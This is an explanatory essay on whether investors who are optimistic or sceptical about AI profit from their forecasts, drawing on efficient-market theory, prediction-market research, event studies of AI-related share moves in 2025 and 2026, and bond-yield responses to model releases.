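# Do Markets Reward AI Optimists or AI Sceptics? Share Prices, Venture Funding and the Returns to Forecasts

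## How a forecast about AI turns into a gain or a loss

Since late 2022 the US stock market has come to depend heavily on the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models and those that supply the chips and data centres the models run on. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, eight of the ten largest US companies are technology companies, and those ten make up 40% of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. An optimist expects more from AI than most investors do, and a sceptic expects less, so a person who thinks AI will double a company's sales is still a sceptic if most investors expect sales to triple. Optimists have bought shares in AI companies or funded start-ups, while sceptics have stayed away or bet on a fall. Each camp tends to treat its gains as proof that it understood the technology, but whether they prove that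 depends on how a forecast turns into money.

The boom began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI companies rely on, became its symbol, although six other US technology shares have gained more since that day, according to a ranking in Wisevoter's *Nvidia Ranks Seventh Among Top Tech Stocks Since ChatGPT* (2026). In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost far less to train than comparable ones, and a day later OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Spending kept rising. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter to 25 January 2026, and in November it reported $115.8 billion for its latest quarter. Share prices were more volatile. AI shares fell sharply in July, and the S&P 500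 set a record on 6 October, lost about $8 trillion in value over the next six weeks, then regained about $3 trillion on 23 November. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index that leans towards technology, were on track for their worst November since 2008. On 4 December they closed at 7,297.07 and 24,186.78, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributed that day's losses to doubt that AI can earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres.

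### Capability, business and price

People arguing about whether investors overrate AI often confuse three kinds of forecast. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do and when. A business forecast predicts an AI company's sales, costs, profit or survival. A price forecast predicts how a share price or market index will move. A person can easily be right about one and wrong about another.

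In autumn 2026, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6.2. At the end of November, the company's annualised revenue (recent sales, scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion. According to Xinhua, that was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter. Someone who correctly predicted the better model would have been wrong to infer better sales from it.

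An investor can be right about a company's business and still lose money on its shares. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in a year, beating investors' expectations, but its shares fell 23% in the week it announced the results. Investors were also worried about AI spending, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive, had resigned days earlier. When the board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, the shares jumped 33%. An investor who correctly forecast the revenue growth and bought at the start of the bad week would have lost almost a quarter of the money by selling on the Friday, but gained about 2% by holding until Monday.

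The internet boom of the 1990s is the standard example of a good capability forecast paired with a terrible price forecast. People who expected the internet to remake shopping and communication were right, but the Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Sceptics can also gain despite being wrong about capability. Anyone who sold their AI shares on 6 October 2026 because they believed chatbots would never do useful office work avoided the same losses as someone who sold for a good reason.

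### What the price already contains

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, so the price a buyer will pay depends on the profits they expect. Booth (2026), in *AI may change the world. It just won't change how you invest*, explains that a trade needs a buyer and a seller who both accept the price, and that millions of trades a day push share prices towards a reasonable level. That level already reflects what investors expect. If most of them think a chipmaker's sales will double, they have paid for the doubling in advance, and there is no particular reason for the shares to rise when it happens. A forecast therefore earns money only if it correctly predicts whether the company will do better or worse than investors expect.

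Suppose a company's shares trade at $130, and investors pay $1 per share for each $1 billion of yearly revenue they expect the company to reach. The price then implies future revenue of $130 billion. A sceptic who forecasts $60 billion sells the share short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. Revenue comes in at $110 billion, the share falls to $110, and the sceptic makes $20, less the fee for borrowing.

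The sceptic's revenue forecast of 60 missed by 50, while the 130 implied by the share price missed by only 20. The short sale still made $20, because all that mattered to the trade was whether revenue would fall short of 130. A forecast of 0 or 129 would have led to the same trade and the same gain. An optimist who forecast 135 and bought the share missed by 25, half the sceptic's error, but lost $20.

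An optimist can forecast revenue more accurately than the market and still lose money. Suppose the price again implies revenue of $130 billion, the optimist forecasts $150 billion and buys, and revenue comes in at $145 billion. The optimist's forecast was off by $5 billion and the market's by $15 billion. If investors still paid $1 for each billion, the share would rise to $145 and the optimist would gain $15. But if interest rates have gone up, or investors have grown nervous about AI, they might now pay only 80 cents for each billion. The share would then trade at 0.80 × 145 = $116, and the optimist would lose $14.

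| Trader | Revenue forecast | Revenue implied by price | Actual revenue | Forecast's error | Price's error | Share price afterwards | Result per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, sells short | 60 | 130 | 110 | 50 | 20 | $110 | +$20 |
| Optimist, buys | 135 | 130 | 110 | 25 | 20 | $110 | −$20 |
| Optimist, buys | 150 | 130 | 145 | 5 | 15 | $116 | −$14 |

The sceptic's luck and the last optimist's bad luck are not quite symmetrical. An inaccurate forecaster can profit just by missing in the right direction, but an accurate one cannot lose through the forecast alone. As long as investors keep paying $1 for each billion, a forecaster who is nearer to the outcome than the price is will not lose, trading costs aside. A losing forecast would have to be on the wrong side of the price, which would put the price between the forecast and the outcome, and therefore nearer to the outcome.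 An accurate forecaster loses only if investors change what they pay for revenue, costs exceed the gain, or a lender forces an early sale.

### The basic trades and the yardsticks

The most the sceptic can gain by shorting the $130 share is $130, if the company becomes worthless, but the possible loss has no limit because the share can rise to any price. A put option, which is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, limits the loss to the amount paid for it. If the sceptic pays $12 for the right to sell at $130 and the share falls to $110, the right is worth $20 and the sceptic makes $8. If the share stays above $130 until the date passes, the sceptic loses the $12, even if the company collapses a week later. The put also requires a more demanding forecast, because the sceptic profits only if the share falls below $118 before the right expires.

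Leverage means investing borrowed money on top of one's own. An optimist who buys the $130 share with $65 of savings and a $65 loan loses $20 when it falls to $110, the same amount as an owner who didn't borrow. But that $20 is 31% of the optimist's savings, compared with 15% for the other owner. If the share falls to $65, the optimist loses all the savings invested, because the share is then worth only enough to repay the loan.

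Investors judge a return against a benchmark, usually the return on a broad market index such as the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq Composite. An optimist who made 15% on AI shares in a year when the benchmark returned 20% would have done better to buy the index. The abnormal return is the part of a share's return that the movement of the whole market does not explain. On 4 December 2026 Nvidia fell 7.81% and the S&P 500 fell 1.47%, so by simple subtraction Nvidia's abnormal return was −6.34%. Against the Nasdaq Composite, which fell 2.37%, it was −5.44%. Researchers usually also allow for how strongly a share tends to move with the market. If Nvidia typically moved twice as far as the S&P 500, the market would account for 2.94 percentage points of the fall and the abnormal return would be −4.87%.

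### How accuracy and profit come apart

It is hard to check what a share price implies, because nobody publishes the revenue expectations behind it. Prediction markets avoid this problem. On an exchange such as Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 50 cents implies a probability of 50%.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example similar to the sceptic's short sale. The price implies a 50% chance, a forecaster says 90%, and the true chance is 60%. The forecaster is off by 30 points and the price by only 10. But each contract costs 50 cents and is worth 60 on average, so the forecaster gains an average of 10 cents on each. With the same price and true chance, a forecaster who says 45% is off by only 15 points, but 45% is below the price, so this forecaster bets against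 the event and loses an average of 10 cents on each contract.

Gu and colleagues also derive a formula for the profit. It applies to a betting rule that stakes more the further the forecast lies from the price:

expected profit = (forecast's accuracy score − price's accuracy score) + (gap between forecast and price) − (cost of trading)

One common accuracy score is minus the squared error, summed over the two outcomes (the event happens, or it does not). The gap between the forecast and the price is squared and summed in the same way. For the forecaster who said 90%, the squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. For the price it is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The accuracy term is therefore −0.16, a penalty for forecasting worse than the market. The gap term is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Before trading costs, the expected profit is 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16, which is positive because the gap term is larger than the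 accuracy penalty. Gu and colleagues conclude that a profitable forecast has to differ enough from the market while staying accurate enough, and that a profit does not imply accuracy.

Gu and colleagues show that accurate forecasters can also lose money, even when what investors will pay doesn't change. Suppose an event has three possible outcomes, and the market puts 89% on the second, which in truth has a 10% chance. The forecaster is closer to the truth overall, but disagrees with the market most about the first outcome, giving it 61% where the price implies 10% and the true chance is 5%. A forecaster who bets on that outcome pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5. Investing in AI often looks like this, since a person can have a better overall picture than the market of which companies will win and still buy the wrong one. Gu and colleagues also note that on leaderboards that turn AI models'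 forecasts into trades, every model lost money, although several forecast more accurately than the market.

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms pay for professional forecasts that, on the usual error statistics, often do about as well as a naive model. They found that those statistics were only very weakly related to the profits a forecast produced. Getting the direction right seems to matter more, and a forecast can do that despite large errors. In a worked exercise from the Economics Network, a British resource for economics teachers, one forecast has a mean squared error of about 11 and another of about 44,558, but only the second passes a test of skill at predicting ups and downs. *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) found that profit tracked direction more closely than size of error, though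 in the paper's theoretical part a correct direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade.

### Why a public forecast should earn nothing extra

Suppose the sceptic in the worked example publishes the forecast of 60 and the reasons for it. Investors who find the reasons convincing sell, and the price falls until the remaining owners are content to hold. By the time someone reads the forecast the next morning, the price already reflects the argument.

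In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" available information. In such a market, no trading system that uses only that information can expect to earn more than the normal return for the risk. Fama sorted tests of market efficiency by the information they cover: past prices in the weak form, all public information in the semi-strong form, and private information as well in the strong form. A blog post about AI is public, so it falls under the semi-strong form. The economist John Cochrane, writing for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, summed up the evidence since then. He wrote that market newsletters and trading rules forecast share prices essentially no better than luck, and that professional managers do not systematically beat an unmanaged, diversified portfolio. Cochrane also warns that the evidence people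 usually see is misleading, because only the winners get written about.

Election forecasts give a cleaner test, since they are public and precise. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scores each forecaster by the profit of a hypothetical trader who follows the forecast. In the 2024 US presidential contests, no poll-based model would have made money against Kalshi's prices. A trader who followed the prices on a rival exchange, Polymarket, would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national contests, so Kalshi's prices did not reflect all public information. But the same trader would have lost money on the races for governor, and the presidential profits all come from a single election.

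Booth applies the argument to AI, expecting the technology to do a great deal of good but doubting that anyone can pick its winners. Booth writes that only one of the 20 leading telecom shares of 1999 survived 25 years in its corporate form. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that merged on good terms presumably also counts as gone. Booth advises owning the whole market, including AI shares.

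Fama never took the hypothesis to be literally true, and named three places where it might fail: trading costs, information that is not free to everybody, and disagreement about what information means. *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (Fama, 1991) makes the absence of trading and information costs a precondition of the strict version. Finding out what a new AI model can do takes time and skill, and a person who does that work may earn something for it. Private information is a clearer exception. Cochrane notes that prices usually react strongly when inside information comes out, so they cannot have reflected it before. The staff of an AI company see a model before the public does, though the law restricts what they may do with that knowledge. Fama argued that disagreement does no harm to efficiency unless some investors can consistently make better evaluations of the evidence than those already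 reflected in prices. Most of the dispute about AI optimists and sceptics is about whether such investors exist and whether anyone could have identified them beforehand.

*The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* sets out critics' broader charge that faith in market prices made investors and regulators too lazy to check what shares were really worth, so they missed a bubble. Cochrane replies that an efficient market can crash, provided nobody could have predicted the crash. The AI sell-offs of 2026 do not settle this, because people had been predicting one for years, and a constant warning gives little information about when a sell-off will happen.

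Judging whether an investor has beaten the normal return for the risk requires a theory of what is normal, and Fama conceded that every test of market efficiency is partly a test of that theory. AI shares swing more than the market, so an optimist who beat the S&P 500 with them may have had foresight, or may have earned the ordinary reward for holding risky shares through a good period.

### Paying the forecast and paying the forecaster

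Much of the money that people make from AI forecasts comes through an audience, fees, funding or a salary, and they receive it whether or not a trade on the forecast would have made a profit. A fund manager who charges 2% a year on $1 billion collects about $20 million even in a year when the fund only matches the benchmark. A newsletter writer can wrongly predict a crash every month for three years and keep the subscribers, while a short seller with the same opinion would have run out of money. A founder who forecasts remarkable capabilities can raise funding long before anyone can check the forecast.

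Booth gains from being persuasive about AI shares as well as from being right about them. Booth is the founder and chairman of Dimensional Fund Advisors, an investment firm, and has written a book on investing. Readers who take the column's advice to diversify are the firm's natural customers, though that does not make the advice wrong.

The two rewards for a forecast, trading profit and an audience, also come at different times. If the efficient-market argument is even roughly correct, a forecast loses its trading value once enough investors have read it, and only then does it start to earn an audience. Some short sellers get both rewards by selling the shares first and then publishing their case against the company.

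## How share prices respond to good and bad news about AI

If share prices already reflect what investors expect, only surprises should move them, and bigger surprises should move them further. But share prices move every day for many reasons, most of them unrelated to any one announcement. To isolate the effect of one piece of news, economists use an event study, which measures a share's abnormal return in a short window around the news.

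### How an event study works

The researcher picks an event and a window, which may be a single day or several days on either side of the news. The researcher then takes a stretch of ordinary trading from before the window, often about 250 trading days, and estimates how the share usually moves with the market:

normal return = α + β × market return

Here β (beta) is how far the share tends to move when the market moves 1%, and α (alpha) is its average daily gain or loss when the market stands still. The estimation period has to end before the window opens, or the news itself would change the estimate of what is normal. For each day in the window, the researcher subtracts the normal return from the actual one:

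abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Adding up the abnormal returns for every day in the window gives the cumulative abnormal return. That total means little until the researcher compares it with the share's ordinary variation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the daily abnormal returns in the estimation period, roughly the size of a typical unexplained move, and let the window last L days:

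test statistic = cumulative abnormal return ÷ (σ × √L)

Chance alone gives a statistic above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty. The formula uses a square root because random daily moves partly cancel out, so over four days they typically add up to only twice a single day's move.

Each step involves a choice. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), a study of reports filed by 189 companies in Thailand, tried three definitions of a normal return: the share's own average over the past year, the market formula above, and a longer formula that also allows for company size, valuation, profitability and investment. It also tried windows of one, three and five days on either side of the event. A long window includes the effects of news that leaked early or that prices took time to reflect, but also those of more unrelated news.

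### Nvidia on 27 January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $60 for OpenAI's comparable model, o1-preview. The estimated computing cost of training the base model was about $5.6 million, compared with about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek's cost figures came mostly from the company itself, and later analyses raised doubts about them. Many investors concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

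Investors did not reach that conclusion at once. Taboga dates the main reaction to the trading between Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on the adoption of DeepSeek's model had circulated. By Monday DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. An event study with a one-day window on the release date would have missed nearly all of the reaction.

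Athrappully (2025), in *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*, gives Nvidia's closing prices as $142.62 on the Friday and $118.51 on the Monday, a return of −16.9%. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia had an alpha of 0.2% a day, a beta of 2 and an ordinary daily variation of 3%. Then:

normal return = 0.2% + 2 × (−1.5%) = −2.8%

abnormal return = −16.9% − (−2.8%) = −14.1%

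test statistic = −14.1 ÷ (3 × √1) = −4.7

The result depends little on the assumed values. Any beta between 1 and 3 gives an abnormal return between −15.6% and −12.6%, and a test statistic below −4. Nvidia lost $593.7 billion in market value that day, and the −14.1% estimate implies that the market's movement does not explain roughly $495 billion of that loss.

If anything, that is an underestimate, because Nvidia's own fall helped pull the market down. Choe, reporting for Associated Press, counted 351 shares in the S&P 500 that rose on the day the index dropped. Subtracting the market's return therefore also removes some of the effect of the DeepSeek news. This problem has grown as technology companies have grown, and it is worst for news that affects all of AI, because an event study of one share may attribute most of the effect to the market.

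The pattern of losses supports the idea that investors were thinking about chips. Broadcom, another chipmaker, fell about as much as Nvidia. Vistra, a power producer whose shares had soared on the expectation that AI would need enormous amounts of electricity, fell 28.3%, the most in the S&P 500. Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips, rose 1.9%. If investors had simply lost faith in AI, Meta should have fallen too. Taboga still does not treat these returns as estimates of DeepSeek's effect, partly because companies were reporting quarterly results at the time.

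Investors who bought Nvidia shares after the DeepSeek fall did better than those who sold. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had regained more than 6% by Tuesday afternoon, and the shares ended 2025 at about $186. International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) put them only 2.6% down for the year, even after the severe fall of 5 November 2026. That is about 27% above their price before the DeepSeek fall. Taboga adds that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1, while use of both DeepSeek-style open models and closed models grew. The sellers' forecast that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips was wrong over that period.

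Nvidia's later recovery does not show whether the investors who sold on 27 January panicked or sensibly priced a risk that did not come true. Suppose they saw a one-in-three chance that cheap models would halve the value of the shares. A fall of about 17%, one third of 50%, would have been a fair response, and two times out of three the shares would later have recovered.

### Which companies gained from better models

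Researchers can also compare groups of companies. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang measured how exposed each company's workforce was to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They then built a portfolio that bought shares in highly exposed companies and sold short shares in companies with little exposure. If the whole market rises, gains on the shares bought roughly offset losses on the shares sold short, so the portfolio's return mainly reflects the effect of exposure.

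In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the portfolio earned 5%. In a later version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) estimated the return at 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% over ten trading days. The gap was wider among companies with more data of their own, and was separate from the effect of selling AI products. Hiring and profits after the release suggested that companies were substituting the technology for labour. This is decent evidence that investors responded within days to how AI could affect companies' costs, mostly in the way an optimist would have. But it rests on one event, and any other news that favoured companies with many office workers in early December 2022 could have produced the same result.

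Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied share returns around many AI releases. They built a measure of AI consumption from the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of worldwide use. A company's AI beta is their estimate of how strongly its shares moved with this measure. Around releases by the leading AI developers, companies with high AI betas outperformed those with low ones by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant.

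Investors could benefit without trading on release days. From January 2024 to April 2026, the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas beat the lowest fifth by 0.60% a week, and by 0.34% a week when Borri and colleagues removed the weeks with major releases. This wasn't simply a bet on chipmakers, because the highest exposure was in retail and a weekly gap of 0.35% remained after controlling for the returns of a semiconductor portfolio. However, the sample stops in April 2026, before the year's worst falls, and Borri and colleagues caution that it covers an early and fast-moving phase. The gap could be a reward for risk, or it could reflect investors repeatedly raising their expectations during a good run.

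### What bond yields reveal about faster AI progress

Share prices are a poor gauge of whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that rapid growth would raise companies' profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, so shares might rise or fall. If investors feared that AI would cause human extinction, shares would fall. Real interest rates (after inflation) should rise in both cases, because people who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now, and borrowers have to offer higher rates when people save less.

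The standard formula, the Ramsey rule, with a term for extinction added, is:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth rate + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, one extra percentage point of growth a year raises the real interest rate by two points, and one extra point of yearly extinction risk raises it by one. Chow and colleagues define the good version of transformative AI as growth above 30% a year. Growth that fast would by itself add more than 60 points to the real interest rate if γ is 2, or more than 30 if γ is 1.

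Actual rates have been far below that. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He inferred that investors were not highly confident of explosive growth. The test only rules out the extreme capability forecasts, though. Halperin said that growth of 5%, which would still be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

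Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured how yields on US government bonds changed around major AI model releases. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it to maturity. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The windows ran 15 or 30 trading days either side of each release, partly because outside experts sometimes had a model before the public did. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so many windows overlapped, and Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day in the window and adds the effects up.

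Bond yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 1%.

To test whether chance could easily explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random trading dates, with the same number in each year as the releases, and measured how often the random dates gave a change as extreme. They also kept the release dates fixed and shifted the whole series of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. They then split the releases by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) after each one on Metaculus, a site where people forecast events without betting on them. The table gives p-values for the ten-year bond. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme if releases had no effect.

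| Releases | Number | Random dates, ±15 days | Random dates, ±30 days | Shifted yields, ±15 days | Shifted yields, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Forecast moved earlier | 17 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Forecast moved later | 13 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Yields fell around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. The evidence for this is strong over the shorter window and weak over the longer one. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis leaving out each possible combination of one, two or three releases, in case a coincidence such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 had driven the result. The direction of the result stayed the same, but it was no longer statistically significant when they left out some combinations of two or three.

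The fall in yields is also the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts, since yields should have risen if investors had taken the releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger. Under the standard model, the fall implies that the average release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an economy with no scarcity) by 0.098 points. Across 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, which is hard to believe when investors were paying record prices for AI shares over much of the same period. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations.

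Several economists have explained how falling bond yields could be consistent with optimism about AI. In a model by Caleb Maresca, growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract given in Marginal Revolution's blog post *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Andrews and Farboodi's account of the mechanism, AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets, and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less. Another explanation is that AI gains go to wealthy households, which save more of what they get. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, attributes falling yields to the prospect that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little movement in the price of insurance against a US government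 default, which counts against this explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi's sample consists almost entirely of closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 releases, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by roughly as much around open ones, so the effect across all releases was about zero. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. But if two similar technologies move yields in opposite directions, progress in AI capability alone cannot explain the changes. Björkegren suggests that investors may care who will collect the gains.

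Andrews and Farboodi also checked the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares and found no clear response to either kind of release. This fits with Borri and colleagues' results if a new model mostly shifts market value between companies and barely changes the total. An optimist who correctly predicted the next strong model and bought the index, or even Nvidia, beforehand would therefore not have reliably profited from the prediction.

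### When better AI lowers share prices

A company that sells work AI can now do more cheaply may lose value when AI improves. Investors acted on this fear in February 2026, when shares in software and related services fell. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) presents an exploratory event study of that period. The events include a signal from Anthropic on 27 January about AI in service delivery and the market's reaction around 24 February. Around the February date, shares fell most steeply among service vendors, whose revenue depends most directly on slow, expensive modernisation of other firms' systems.

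Trading volume was about twice normal among these vendors (an abnormal log volume of 0.73, and e^0.73 ≈ 2.1) and in the comparison group, and about 1.4 times normal among financial companies that use such services. Heavy trading was therefore widespread, but the sharp price falls were concentrated among companies that AI threatened, which makes a general panic less likely. The evidence is thin, though, because the window covers only the event day and the days on either side, and something else happened the day before.

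That Monday, 23 February, investors were discussing an essay by Citrini Research that described the economy as if looking back from June 2028. In its scenario, companies replace white-collar workers with AI, the workers cut their spending, and companies respond to weak demand by investing in still more AI. Output rises while labour income collapses, which the essay called "ghost GDP". According to Morningstar's *A lesson in humility in the face of AI disruption*, the damage in the scenario then spreads from a ruined software industry to credit card companies and private lenders. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq fell more than 1%, and commentators attributed at least part of the fall to the essay.

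An event study of the S&P 500 could not confirm that the scenario caused the fall. If the index ordinarily varies by about 1% a day, a fall of slightly more than 1% has a test statistic near −1, and falls of that size are common. Better evidence is that software, credit card and private credit shares all fell, because the scenario singled out those industries.

The essay told a story about the future and reported no new AI system or company results. Halperin, in the Mercatus Center interview, doubted that the story held together, because income equals output and somebody has to receive and spend what companies stop paying in wages. The interviewer, David Beckworth, described the market's response as alleged. He also recalled that the economist Alex Imas had tested the argument in several models and found that it needed extreme assumptions. If Halperin and Imas are right, some people sold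 shares because of a bad argument. Halperin drew a more favourable lesson, that investors care about profits ten or twenty years away as well as current ones.

Citrini's scenario combines a very optimistic forecast of AI capability with a grim forecast of share prices. Someone who believed that AI would soon replace most office workers could have sold software shares on that belief, while someone who thought chatbots were overrated could have bought them. Eisfeldt and colleagues, by contrast, found that in 2022 investors rewarded companies whose employees did work that AI could help with or take over. In 2026 investors punished companies whose products consisted of such work. Better AI was good or bad news for shareholders depending on whether the company or its customers would keep the savings.

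### The falls of July to December 2026

The market falls in the second half of 2026 were larger, and almost every one coincided with several pieces of news.

| Date in 2026 | Market move | News about AI | Competing causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–17 July | S&P 500 −1.5%, Nasdaq 100 −3.1%, semiconductor index −5.8% | Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 | Company results, a wider repricing of chip shares, renewed US–Iran war |
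| 6 October to late November | S&P 500 lost about $8 trillion from its record | Doubts about returns on AI spending | Interest rates, inflation, the midterm elections |
| 5 November | Semiconductor index −12.25% | Doubts about the AI spending boom | Democratic gains in the midterms and fear of tougher regulation |
| 27 November | S&P 500 +1.61%, Nasdaq Composite +2.31% | Little that was new | Bargain-hunting, thin holiday trading |
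| 4 December | S&P 500 −1.47%, Nasdaq Composite −2.37% | OpenAI's revenue below its internal target | Nvidia's late filing and Senate questioning, a weak jobs report |

The main indexes fell about as much in July 2026 as in the DeepSeek episode of January 2025, but Taboga shows that investors sold different companies. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% both times, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 3.0% and 3.1%. Nvidia fell 17.0% in January and 4.6% in July, while two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1% that month. Kimi K3 was nearly as capable as the best American models but, unlike R1, not dramatically cheaper. Running a standard set of tests cost about $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

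Taboga thinks investors saw another credible supplier of strong models, which hurts developers that have little else to sell. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop AI models but have other large businesses, and none of them lost more than 1.3%. Moonshot temporarily had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, which does not suggest that demand for chips was falling. The renewed war and the repricing of chip shares make it impossible to say how much of the semiconductor index's 5.8% fall was due to Kimi K3. Taboga doesn't estimate this, and warns that the model's effect could have been larger than the whole fall, because good news on the same days may have hidden part of it.

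An event study is poorly suited to the slide that followed the record of 6 October, because the slide lasted about six weeks. Over 30 trading days, ordinary variation is about 5.5 times that of a single day (√30), so a researcher would need a very large abnormal return to rule out chance. Interest rates were another possible cause of the slide throughout the autumn. At 4% a year, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $67.56 today, and at 5% it is worth $61.39, or 9% less. Companies that expect most of their profits far in the future, as many AI companies do, lose the most value when rates rise.

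AI can also affect share prices through interest rates. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that surging investment in data centres pushes rates up, although weaker investment in housing was offsetting this in August. An optimist who correctly forecast the data-centre boom may therefore have lost money partly because the boom pushed up rates. By late November, traders considered a December rate rise almost certain after data showed faster growth and rising inflation.

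On Thursday 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, closed at 9,011.14 after its biggest one-day percentage fall since March 2020. International Business Times linked the selling to investors reassessing the AI spending boom after the Democrats' victory. Reuters attributed November's losses to worries about tougher AI regulation and to expectations that interest rates would stay high. Most of any reaction to the result alone should have come on Wednesday, unless the outcome or its meaning took longer to become clear. *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (Reuters, 2026), published during Thursday's trading, described the fall as the latest in a series that autumn, so investors had been selling before the vote.

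Regulation can reduce a company's earnings without making its technology any worse. Investors who sold because of the election were forecasting politics and profits, so the resulting fall in share prices is no evidence against anyone's forecast of AI capabilities.

Among chipmakers, AMD fell 17.3% that day, Micron 17.46% and Nvidia 9.3%. Despite its fall, Nvidia had an abnormal return of about +3% measured against the semiconductor index.

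In late November, Nvidia's worst week and best day of the month followed its chief executive's resignation and reinstatement as well as its results, so neither is a reliable measure of demand for AI chips. On Friday 27 November, when the exchange was open for only half a day, the S&P 500 closed at 7,298.34 and the Nasdaq Composite at 24,129.50. Investors quoted by Reuters attributed the rise mostly to the selling that had come before it. Jamie Cox of Harris Financial Group called a bounce inevitable because the market was "so oversold". Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management said that short-term investors had cut their borrowing by selling technology shares and might now have to buy them back. If Slimmon was right, some of the fall and some of the rebound were due to investors' borrowing rather than to changes in their views about AI.

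**4 December.** The following Friday is the clearest case of disappointing AI business news, though there were rival explanations for the fall in share prices. Xinhua linked Nvidia's fall to a report that the company would miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. A day earlier, senators had questioned Huang about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. These problems were specific to Nvidia and do not explain why Broadcom and AMD were each down about 8% with an hour of trading left, or why CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, was down 12%.

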